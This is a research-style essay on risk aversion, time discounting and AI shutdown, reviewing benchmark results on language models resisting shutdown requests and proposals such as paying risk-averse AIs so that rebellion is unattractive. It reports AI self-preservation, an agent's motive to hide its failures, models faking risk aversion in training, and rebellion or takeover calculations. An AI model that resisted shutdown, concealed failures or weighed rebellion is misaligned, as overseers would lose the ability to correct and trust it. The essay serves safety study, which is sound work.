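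Thoppe and colleagues offer two algorithms that avoid this error. One updates an estimate of the average exponential quickly and an estimate of the value slowly, using the logarithm of the first estimate to update the second. The other learns the exponential quantity without taking a logarithm, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of its target. Both converge to the recursive solution with probability 1.

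Naskar and colleagues show how fast the two algorithms converge. After n updates, the expected error of either algorithm is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as many updates. These rates hold when the agent learns from one continuous stream of experience, and the designer can set the step sizes without knowing the environment's probabilities. The rates apply to algorithms that store a separate estimate for every state and action. Extending them to neural networks or other approximations remains an open problem.

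Naskar and colleagues also trained agents to cross a grid beside a cliff. The penalty was 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. The shortest route ran along the edge, where the agent had a 2% chance of slipping, and the longest ran along the top row, where it never slipped. With a risk coefficient of 0.0001, the one-estimate algorithm behaved much like a risk-neutral learner, which favoured the edge. With a coefficient of 10, both algorithms chose routes further from the cliff.

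The test confirms that the algorithms can produce cautious behaviour. It does not measure how close that behaviour is to the best policy for the original objective, and its negative rewards do not meet the conditions for the K(1 − β) bound.

### Does time consistency improve performance?

Moghimi and colleagues tested whether time consistency helps in practice on 50 Atari games. Their agents used hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls over time. One agent planned for a single objective fixed at the start of the game and included elapsed time in its state. The other treated each moment as a new start, as the agent in Jaquette's example does if it keeps postponing the risky gamble.

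The consistent agent scored higher in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It kept a considerable advantage over an inconsistent agent that also had a clock, so the improvement did not come only from knowing the time. The experiment used three training runs per game and a fifth of the usual amount of play. It tested consistency in discounting rather than any particular attitude to risk.

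Risk aversion and discounting can interact. In a smaller example, Moghimi and colleagues let an agent choose among six destinations on a grid, where some of the nearer ones were all-or-nothing gambles and the furthest was almost safe. They combined three levels of risk aversion with two kinds of discounting, and each of the six combinations led to a different destination. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer destination and both risk-averse agents choose further ones.

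## Where do the independence assumptions fail in trained agents?

An agent can earn high rewards in training and still make choices that fit neither a sum nor a product of period values. Training selects for good results in the situations it covers, and many patterns of choice can produce the same results in those situations.

The additive form requires additive independence, and the multiplicative form requires utility independence. Both require the independence axiom, because an agent that violates it does not maximise the expectation of any lifetime utility. The calculations with a constant hazard also require hazard independence, meaning the risk of shutdown does not depend on what the agent does, what it has accumulated or what can be inferred from its survival so far.

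### Additive independence and unfinished tasks

Additive independence requires an agent to be indifferent in Richard's test for every pair of periods. Training rewards often discourage this indifference. For example, a coding agent may be rewarded only at the end of a task, if its program passes the tests. Its lifetime utility is then additive over whole tasks but not over single steps, as with the all-or-nothing task described earlier.

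As the agent's work progresses, this changes how much it will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 10% hazard, and no other task follows. The table shows how much an agent that adds up its rewards will give up to avoid each unit of immediate shutdown risk.

| Steps left | Reward of 1 per step | Reward of 10 on completion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
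| 1 | 0.9 | 9.0 |

As a task nears its end, an agent rewarded at each step has less to lose from shutdown, while an agent rewarded for completion has more to lose. An agent that resists shutdown most when it has nearly finished may therefore be risk-neutral across tasks and indifferent to the effort it has already spent.

A test for sunk effort has to hold the remaining work fixed. For example, one agent could have finished 9 steps out of 10 and another 99 out of 100, with the same reward for the last step. If past effort does not matter, both will be equally likely to give up.

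The best evidence on unfinished tasks comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted shutdown requests into records of partly completed software tasks and checked whether seven language models stopped. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last tenth. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. In SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents, it showed no clear trend.

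Some models said they were nearly finished, the stated reason in 14% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then asked for a delay because it had completed a fix but not submitted it. An agent with a completion reward might behave this way. But the test measured position by counting messages, which only roughly indicates how much work remained. Effort spent also grows as a record gets longer, so the results cannot separate sunk effort from nearness to completion.

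### Utility independence, thresholds and sunk effort

An agent satisfies utility independence only if its choices between gambles on the remaining periods don't depend on what it has already achieved. Training with any grader that has a pass mark tends to make those choices depend on past achievement, as in the earlier example of an agent that got credit only for completing ten tasks.

Current models respond strongly to thresholds. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, studied scenarios in which models tended to be risk-averse. In some, a bad outcome only reduced a quantity such as revenue, while in others it triggered a stated event, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Rewording the scenario shifted the certainty equivalent by 0.15–0.24 on a normalised scale in the first group, but by only 0.01–0.06 in the second. The paper tentatively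 suggests that some models treat a stated threshold as a line they must not cross, so they give the same answer however the prompt is worded.

An agent that followed such a rule would be cautious just above the threshold and relaxed far above it, so it would violate utility independence. The study did not vary how far above the threshold the model already was, so it does not show this directly. The violation would not be a fault if the bridge really would close.

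The same study tested whether risk attitudes change with the stakes. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid an even gamble between $5 and $15, and about 15% when the average was $10 million. An exponential utility of money cannot fit both figures. Giving up 5% in the small gamble implies a k of about 0.04 per dollar. With that k, an even chance of $500 or $1,500 would be worth only $517, which is 48% below the average payoff. The models might still have an exponential lifetime utility if they value each extra dollar less than the one before. We cannot rule this out using gambles settled in a single period, because they don't separate the curvature of u from that of φ.

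Past effort can also affect a choice through sunk costs. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) reviews explanations for why people persist with failing projects, including money already spent, a belief that the project is nearly complete and personal responsibility for having started it. Language models learn from text written by people who reason in these ways. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though expected value favoured stopping.

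However, models do not simply copy human persistence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated a game about filling fishing nets that psychologists had designed to study the sunk cost fallacy, and most models differed from the human averages. Advice about someone else's project is also weak evidence of how an agent would treat its own unfinished run.

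*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a related requirement for agents that can be shut down safely. An agent's preferences about its task should not depend on its preferences about the shutdown instruction, or vice versa. This requirement is weaker than utility independence because it covers only sure outcomes. Qwen 3.8 27B may violate it, since its non-compliance rate in tests by Biyani and colleagues was 0.9% on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. But the benchmarks also differed in interface and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain the gap.

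### Do language models obey the independence axiom?

Suppose an agent prefers a certain 12 units to a 50% chance of 20. Its operator then announces a 90% chance of shutting it down before either plan can start. The agent now chooses between a 10% chance of 12 and a 5% chance of 20. The independence axiom requires it to keep its original preference, because the added risk is the same for both plans.

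Many people switch to the larger prize in problems of this kind, a pattern known as the common ratio effect. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a review in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with it. A language model could learn the pattern from human text. Training on expected reward discourages the pattern, but only for the kinds of decisions that training covers.

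Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the independence axiom on small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They recorded which of two lotteries a model preferred, mixed both with the same third lottery, and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned at length before answering satisfied the axioms of expected utility more often than models that did not.

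This test is easy to pass. In the paper's example, one option is a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. Anyone who wants more money will choose the first, including people who show the common ratio effect. The prompt also told the models to maximise their monetary gain. The results show that reasoning helps models follow this instruction, but they provide little evidence about whether a model with its own attitude to risk would obey the axiom.

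Failing such a test is also inconclusive if the model's answers are partly random. *Robust Testing* explains that randomness alone can produce an apparent common ratio effect in an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose an additive agent chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in expected value. In the example above, d is 2 without the shutdown risk and 0.2 with it, so the agent chooses the 12 units 88% of the time without the risk and 55% with it. It will switch from the 12 units to the gamble in 40% of pairs of choices and make the opposite switch in only 7%. Tak and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models always produce their most likely output.

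Indirect evidence suggests that many newer models satisfy the axiom because they calculate expected values. In 2026 tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, OpenAI models chose between a sure 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral because the offers increased in whole tokens. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could explain their reasoning or see all the offers together, both of which make the calculation easier.

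Other studies have found similar results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that reasoning models choose much like a risk-neutral agent, while conversational models are harder to predict. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5 nano accepted 99.9% of gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option and 0.2% of those with a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 84% and 11%, respectively.

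Two other findings do not test the axiom, though they are easy to mistake for tests of it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency when it divided a budget between two goods, including in choices about risk and time. This shows only that some utility function fits the choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models do worst on "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Despite its name, that condition concerns changes to the menu of options, not the mixing of lotteries.

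Tests of choice over time mostly measure patience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Claude and Gemini answered a standard questionnaire about smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Their estimated discount parameter was 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people. Asking Qwen3 models to answer as a heroin user raised their discount parameter by about 60%. The rewards were certain, so these answers don't show whether the models satisfy the independence axiom or how they would choose in Richard's test.

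### Trading points against shutdown

No published test appears to use shutdown as the risk that both lotteries share. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) reports the nearest experiment. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In one version, choosing 3 also led to a shutdown procedure, with its severity given in the prompt on a scale from 0 to 10. A model could avoid shutdown by giving up one point. Other versions replaced shutdown with deletion, reduced computing power, restricted capabilities or more human oversight, and one offered free time for choosing 2.

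The models responded differently to shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched away from 3 at an estimated severity of 0.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at an estimated severity of 3.0. The estimate for GPT-5 was 12.3, which is beyond the end of the scale. Claude Opus 4.1 did not respond to shutdown at any severity, but it avoided deletion at every severity above zero. Across the 48 combinations of model and scenario, the paper classifies five as coherent trade-offs and finds no trade-off in 26.

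A model that only maximized points would give up a point to avoid shutdown only if it expected to play again. The researchers therefore added a sentence saying this was the final round. The models' responses did not fit a strategy of avoiding shutdown to earn more points later.

This is evidence against a lifetime utility based on points, but it cannot be used to estimate k. A severity of 5 is not a 50% chance of shutdown, so the results do not show how many points a model would give up for a given reduction in shutdown risk. A model may also reasonably assign a low probability to a game in a prompt being able to shut it down.

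### Hazard independence when the hazard is unknown

Hazard independence depends on the agent's situation and beliefs as well as its preferences. It holds only if the agent expects the same risk of shutdown whatever it does and however long it has survived, and training gives it little reason to expect this. Training runs end because of time limits, crashes or finished tasks, whereas an operator may stop a deployed agent because of something it did.

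Suppose an additive agent earns value at a rate of 1 and thinks its hazard is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2. Its expected remaining run is 20 units of time under the low hazard and 5 under the high one, so it will give up 12.5 units of value per unit of immediate shutdown risk. If it instead treated the average hazard of 0.125 as certain, it would give up only 8.

For an exponential agent with k = 0.1, m is the average of 0.05/0.15 and 0.2/0.3, which is ½. Its willingness to pay is therefore (2 − 1)/0.1 = 10, which is less than the additive agent's 12.5 because uncertainty about the hazard makes total value more variable.

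Survival is evidence about which hazard the agent faces. After surviving for time t, the probability that the hazard is 0.05 is

1/(1 + exp(−0.15t)).

The table shows how this changes the amount each agent will give up per unit of risk.

| Time survived | Chance that the hazard is 0.05 | k = 0.1 | k = 0 | k = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 82% | 15.4 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
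| 20 | 95% | 18.6 | 19.3 | 19.5 |

All three agents become more reluctant to be shut down the longer they survive, and all approach 20, even though their utility functions and period values have not changed. An observer could easily mistake this learning for attachment to past effort, and a test that varied only the time since the start of the run could not distinguish the two.

The additive agent also becomes more patient. Its discount rate equals its expected hazard, which falls from 12.5% at the start to 7.7% after 10 units of time and 5.7% after 20. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a general version of this effect. If the possible hazards follow a gamma distribution with mean h and shape n, the discount rate at delay t is

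h/(1 + ht/n).

This produces hyperbolic discounting without pure time preference. The agent has no reason to abandon its plans, because the discount rate it planned to use at time 10 is the rate it will use if it is still running then. But an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones also starts each session with its original estimate.

An agent may also dislike not knowing its hazard. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball and let them choose between an urn that was half red and one of unknown composition. Most models almost always chose the half-red urn. An agent that treated shutdown the same way might plan for the worse hazard of 0.2, and it would then value its future at 5 instead of 12.5 and give up less to protect it. The urn test does not establish that models dislike unknown odds, because a model that expected fewer red balls in the unknown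 urn would make the same choice.

### When the agent's conduct changes the hazard

Operators are more likely to shut down an agent that performs badly, so a result in one period can change the chance of reaching the next. Suppose an agent has two periods. In the first, success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. The second is worth 10 if the agent survives. The chance of shutdown between them is 5% after a success and 20% after a failure. An additive agent expects a total of 10.5 if it succeeds and 8 if it fails. Success is therefore worth 2.5, of which 1.5 comes from the lower risk of shutdown.

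This agent has a reason to hide its failures. It would give up as much as 1.5 units of value to hide them if that kept the hazard at 5%, even though its utility is additive. In the survival bandit of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, past results similarly affect termination, through a budget.

An agent may also be able to influence the shutdown mechanism. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a model by Elliott Thornley in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers the lottery it faces when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. The proof assumes that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button, not the interference itself. It also uses a weakened form of the independence axiom, so doubts about whether trained agents satisfy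 that axiom also apply to the theorem.

### What do shutdown tests show about preferences?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI models resist shutdown. According to Thorstad's account, thirteen models solved a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs.

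Small changes in wording had large effects. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt said to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. It found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and that it stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that models also stopped resisting when the prompt told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong preference for its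 own survival should have resisted more.

These experiments don't show whether models avoid shutdown as a means to an end. A model with the goal of finishing its task has a reason to stay on until then, even if it places no value on survival itself. Clearer instructions may remove that reason by changing how the model interprets its task.

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of work. Their 63,000 evaluations covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of the three datasets, six kinds of shutdown request and ten positions in each record. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Average non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

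An earlier version of the experiment had no signature check, and resistance was usually much higher. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The correct response to these was to continue the task.

| Model | Terminal-Bench non-compliance, with signature check | Without signature check | Stopped by fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
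| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why a resistance rate does not measure preference. It ignored 23% of unsigned requests to stop but none of those it could verify, which suggests that its resistance came from uncertainty about the source rather than a preference against stopping. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always obeyed, but it also obeyed most of the fake requests.

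Doubt about whether the request is genuine does not explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the system had confirmed that it was. About a quarter of the non-compliant responses there put the task first. Another 19% accepted the shutdown but selected the action for postponing it, which looks more like confusion about the controls than resistance. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and a reason a model states may not be the one that determined its choice.

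The tests also measure only what a model does after a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant. The goals came from the prompt, and a model pursuing a goal acquired in training might behave differently. Models may also have recognised the benchmarks as tests. SWE-chat is more convincing on this point, because AI judges rated its transcripts about as likely to be evaluations as they rated transcripts of real use.

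### An unstable utility, or none at all?

These results may mean that a model has a lifetime utility that changes with the prompt. In the token gambles, Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.6 when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a human. Tak and colleagues found that a prompt describing fear almost entirely stopped Qwen3 from gambling. Most frontier models also switch sharply from the gamble to the sure amount as that amount rises. An economist could fit a utility function to each context, but that function would not carry over to the next.

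Models may instead have no lifetime utility and follow rules that fit the situation, such as calculating expected value when a prompt contains numbers or stopping when an operator tells them to. Thorstad notes more generally in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that it may not be obvious that expected-utility maximisation is a good model of artificial agents.

In the token gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved like a risk-neutral agent, whether it was choosing for itself, a human or another AI. It also chose an even chance of making 80% or 10% of its decisions without human review over a guaranteed 34%, because the gamble averaged 45%. An agent that was risk-neutral about its task output would give up some of that output to avoid shutdown. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in almost every test with a signature check, including when it had unfinished work.

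Lifetime utility could still describe the model if the model also values obeying its operator. This is possible, and Claude Opus 5's answers show that the quantities stated in a prompt may not be what a model values. Opus 5 preferred making 14% of its decisions independently over taking the same gamble, and explained that it did not see oversight as something to minimise. But if the utility function includes obedience, a value of k estimated from gambles over tokens or money no longer predicts how the model will respond to shutdown. A utility function that can depend on every detail of a prompt can fit any behaviour, so it predicts nothing.

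The second explanation fits the shutdown results better, at least for the current models with the lowest resistance. It also accounts for the models in *Beyond Mimicry* that gave the same answer at every severity of shutdown. The first explanation works reasonably well for gambles within a single context.

A better experiment would keep the wording fixed and vary the size of the risk, the value of the remaining work and how much the agent must give up to remove the risk. An additive agent would give up twice as much to remove a 2% risk of shutdown as to remove a 1% risk. If rewording the prompt changed both amounts by the same proportion, that would suggest an unstable utility. A model that followed a rule might give up nothing at either level of risk when told to allow shutdown, and any amount when told to finish the task.

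## How do proposals for agents that accept shutdown change the trade-off?

A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows why an agent that prefers to stay on would interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of pressing the button if the agent leaves it alone, and a 10% chance if the agent tries to prevent this. Trying to prevent the press then raises the agent's chance of staying on from 50% to 90%.

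As Thorstad restates it, the proof makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a prospect it likes better.
- It does not mind if probability moves between two prospects that it finds equally good, which is a weak form of the independence axiom.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards from them.
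- It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

Any agent that maximises expected utility meets the first four conditions, so the theorem covers both additive and exponential agents, whatever their attitude to risk. It doesn't show how much value an agent would give up to avoid shutdown, because the last assumption is that interference loses the agent nothing. If interference does lose it some value, the agent compares that loss with the most it would give up to survive. An additive agent with an expected future value of 10 would give up as much as 4 to cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%.

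### What does a shutdown request change?

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he doubts that it describes the most important case, in which people ask an agent to stop because it is about to cause a catastrophe. Such a request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent values its future at 10 if all goes well and at −100 if it is about to do serious harm. If it puts the chance of harm at 1%, it expects 8.9 from continuing. If the request raises that chance to 15%, it expects −6.5 and prefers to stop. The theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will press the button.

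A request can also make the sixth assumption false. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that respects people's wishes may not mind touching a button nobody has mentioned, but object to blocking the button after someone has asked it to stop.

Both replies require an agent that cares about what people want, or at least about the harm they fear. An agent that cares only about making paperclips would learn from the request that the shutdown button will probably be pressed, but little else that matters to it. Thornley argues that training may fail to produce full alignment. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent is still very different from one that continues towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. They disagree about what training produces, which the theorem cannot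 settle.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed that question in 2023 with a theorem about unfamiliar situations. They start with any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, then swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning. If the agent discounts the future little enough, shutdown is no longer best. If training makes both reward functions equally likely, staying on is best under at least half of the possible reward functions, and that share rises with the number of such states. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. His argument is persuasive for current language models, which clearly apply lessons from one situation to another, but it does not establish which lesson about shutdown they apply.

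### Paying agents that dislike risk

Thornley has since helped to develop two proposals for agents whose goals turn out wrong. The newer one, which he wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, leaves the agent with a preference for staying on but makes dangerous ways of doing so unattractive. Companies would train AIs towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's net worth plus the present value of the payments it expects. They would then pay AIs for their work and let them spend the money as they liked, subject to safety checks.

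The function u(w) is the exponential form applied to money. It comes from multiplying (1 − exp(−kS))/k by k, which changes no choices, and replacing k with α and S with w. The AI is therefore temporally risk-averse about its income. If α = 0.01 per dollar, a gamble with equal chances of paying $100 on each of two dates or nothing on either is worth only $57 to the AI.

In Forethought's main example, an AI has a 50% chance of seizing unlimited resources by rebelling, and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the promised sum x, and otherwise it gets nothing. Unlimited resources have a utility of 1, so the AI cooperates if

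0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Solving this gives x > 100 · ln(51), or about $393.20, so $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has that present value.

Risk aversion is not enough to produce such a small figure. The table shows the payment needed if a successful rebellion is worth $1 trillion and the probabilities stay the same.

| Utility of wealth | Payment needed for cooperation |
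|---|---|
| w (additive) | $980 billion |
| √w | $961 billion |
| ln(1 + w) | $582 billion |
| Exponential, α = 0.000001 | $3.9 million |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 | $394 |

The square root and the logarithm are both concave, but they have no upper limit, so a large enough prize can still outweigh any fixed payment. Exponential utility can never exceed 1, and at α = 0.01 a few hundred dollars brings the AI close to that limit.

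If p is the chance of payment and q the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment must exceed

(1/α) · ln(p/(p − q)).

With q at 50%, the AI needs $81 if p is 90% and $622 if p is 50.1%. If p is no higher than q, no payment is enough.

The result is the same however much the AI already owns, provided that it keeps its savings after a failed rebellion. If people would confiscate its savings, they are forfeitable value and give the AI a further reason to cooperate. With α = 0.01 and $70 in such savings, it would refuse a 50% chance of unlimited resources even if nobody offered it more money.

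The AI is still not indifferent to shutdown, because it would lose its future wages. Suppose it is certain to receive another $393 unless it is shut down immediately. It will give up $41 to remove a 1% risk of shutdown, while an additive AI would give up only $3.93. Temporal risk aversion does not always raise willingness to pay for survival, but it has its largest effect when income is guaranteed, as here. An operator could remove this motive by promising to pay the remaining wages at shutdown, which would turn them into banked value.

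### Can a cautious agent do bold work?

If an exponential agent refuses a gamble once, it also refuses any number of independent copies of that gamble. Forethought counts this as an advantage, because the AI cannot reason its way back to risk neutrality by considering how often it will face similar choices. But an operator who runs many agents usually wants each of them to maximise average output, and the same property would lower that output if it governed the operator's own projects.

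Forethought's answer is to make the AI averse to risk in its own income and then design its pay so that it is neutral about results. Hedge funds do something similar with bonuses for traders. Suppose an AI's work receives a score y between 0 and 1. If the operator pays it

−(1/α) · ln(1 − 0.9y),

its utility is 0.9y, so it maximises the average score. With α = 0.01, a score of 0.5 earns $60 and a score of 1 earns $230. The better result has to earn almost four times as much because the AI values each extra dollar less than the one before.

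Forethought proposes using the same calculation during training, in a method it calls Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning. The designer leaves the rewards unchanged and pays the AI at each step, choosing the amounts so that the utility of the AI's accumulated payments rises in line with its accumulated reward. Expected reward and expected utility then rank policies in the same order. This reverses the method described earlier, in which the designer kept the period values and transformed the reward.

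Because of the equal ranking, ordinary training for ability can also reward the intended attitude to money. But an AI that ignored the payments and maximised reward would earn just as much reward, so the designer cannot tell from performance in this training which of the two AIs they have produced.

Direct choices between gambles are more informative. Forethought also proposes offering AIs small lotteries for real money and reinforcing the choices that are best under the target utility. But choices between lotteries with small prizes reveal little about α. At α = 0.01, an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $4.88, only 12 cents below its average payout, while an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $38, which is $12 below.

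### Does trained risk aversion carry over to high stakes?

No company can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so the AI must learn caution from small gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether that caution extends to much larger gambles. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices with prizes of up to $100. They then had it choose, at astronomical stakes, between a safe option labelled "Cooperate" and riskier options with larger prizes.

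| Training method | Share choosing "Cooperate" |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adding a "risk-averse" direction to the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, including some exact ties | about 70% |

The learned caution extended at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. However, they conclude that the caution is not consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

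The remaining errors suggest that the model has not learned the exponential function. That function is almost flat for large gains, so an agent should choose between them mainly by comparing probabilities, which is easier than the calculation needed for small gains. An error rate of 30% would also be dangerous in an agent with repeated opportunities. If its choices were independent, it would have a 97% chance of taking the risky option at least once in ten attempts.

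Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach models caution as a character trait. They wrote short first-person "constitutions" describing the model as risk-averse but willing to accept clearly good bets. A frozen copy of each model, with the constitution in its prompt, taught a second copy that did not see the constitution. The student trained on 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty, none of which used the benchmark's menus of options with numerical odds.

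The students were competitive with models trained directly on the benchmark. When the researchers changed how the decision was presented, for example by hiding it in a larger task or requiring a tool call, the best students on two Qwen models made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the benchmark. On two Gemma models, benchmark training worked at least as well.

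These results use the best of twelve constitutions, and selecting the best one favours character training. On average, the Qwen students improved much less than the Gemma students. The larger Gemma student also became too cautious. It answered without calculating and rejected the favourable gamble in every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

As a side effect of character training, all four models became more likely to say that they preferred immediate rewards. The exponential form predicts some impatience in an agent that might be shut down. But a questionnaire cannot show whether the models inferred this preference from their new attitude to risk or absorbed a general impression of a cautious character.

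### Limits and objections

Forethought accepts that its scheme fails if an AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it. It hopes to use weaker AIs to help align such an AI before anyone builds it. The weaker AIs may also doubt that people will pay them, since developers control most of what these AIs see and users will make false offers. The proposal recommends keeping a public record of payments and setting up channels that carry only honest offers.

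α must be low enough to keep the AI from stealing small sums, but a very low α makes its cooperation more expensive. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates at α = 0.01 but steals once α exceeds about 0.07. At α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and buying its cooperation in the main example would cost about $1,000 a day.

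Losses cause more trouble than gains, because exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower one. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI with α = 0.01 wants more blue paperclips and fewer red ones. It gives up an almost certain, unlimited supply of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an AI might refuse useful instructions that slightly increase the risk of something terrible.

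Payment helps if the AI can use the money to soften a catastrophe. If it has a 50% chance of doing so, it will tolerate instructions that double the risk of catastrophe, and at 90% it will tolerate a tenfold increase. To accept an instruction that raised a tiny risk a thousandfold, it would need a 99.9% chance. Forethought therefore advises against combining this utility function with the goal of maximising human welfare.

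A related objection concerns AIs that do research on aligning more powerful AIs. If people ignore an honest AI's advice, the AI may lose everything when the next system takes over, so rebelling might look safer. Thornley replies that an AI can usually gain something it values before a catastrophe, for instance by making paperclips now if it wants paperclips. Suppose honest advice has a 99% chance of leading to catastrophe, and rebellion has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe before the AI has gained anything. Honest advice is then better for the AI if its chance of gaining something before the catastrophe is above about 49.5%. The reply is weaker for goals that depend on the distant future, since an early gain may not last.

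A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the concern that an AI that rebels only when it is almost sure to win gives no early warning. The reply was that an AI could instead sell evidence of its own misalignment, which would avoid the damage of a failed rebellion. Such evidence might persuade the public less than a rebellion attempt would. This approach also depends on the AI accepting the deal, and a very cautious AI might prefer to reveal nothing.

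An AI with ambitious goals might pretend to be risk-averse during training. Forethought thinks risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can deceive in this way, but calls its claims about training speculative. The experiments so far do not test this, because they measure how models answer questions about hypothetical prizes.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

The other proposal is to design agents that have no preference about when shutdown comes. Ordinary indifference is too fragile for this purpose. If an agent is exactly indifferent between stopping now and running for another ten periods, adding a dollar to either option makes the agent prefer that option.

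Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one complete run. An agent that wants money for its user would prefer a three-period run that earns $5 to a three-period run that earns $3. But it would choose at random between the three-period run that earns $5 and a four-period run that earns $1 million. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so choosing at random counts as having no preference.

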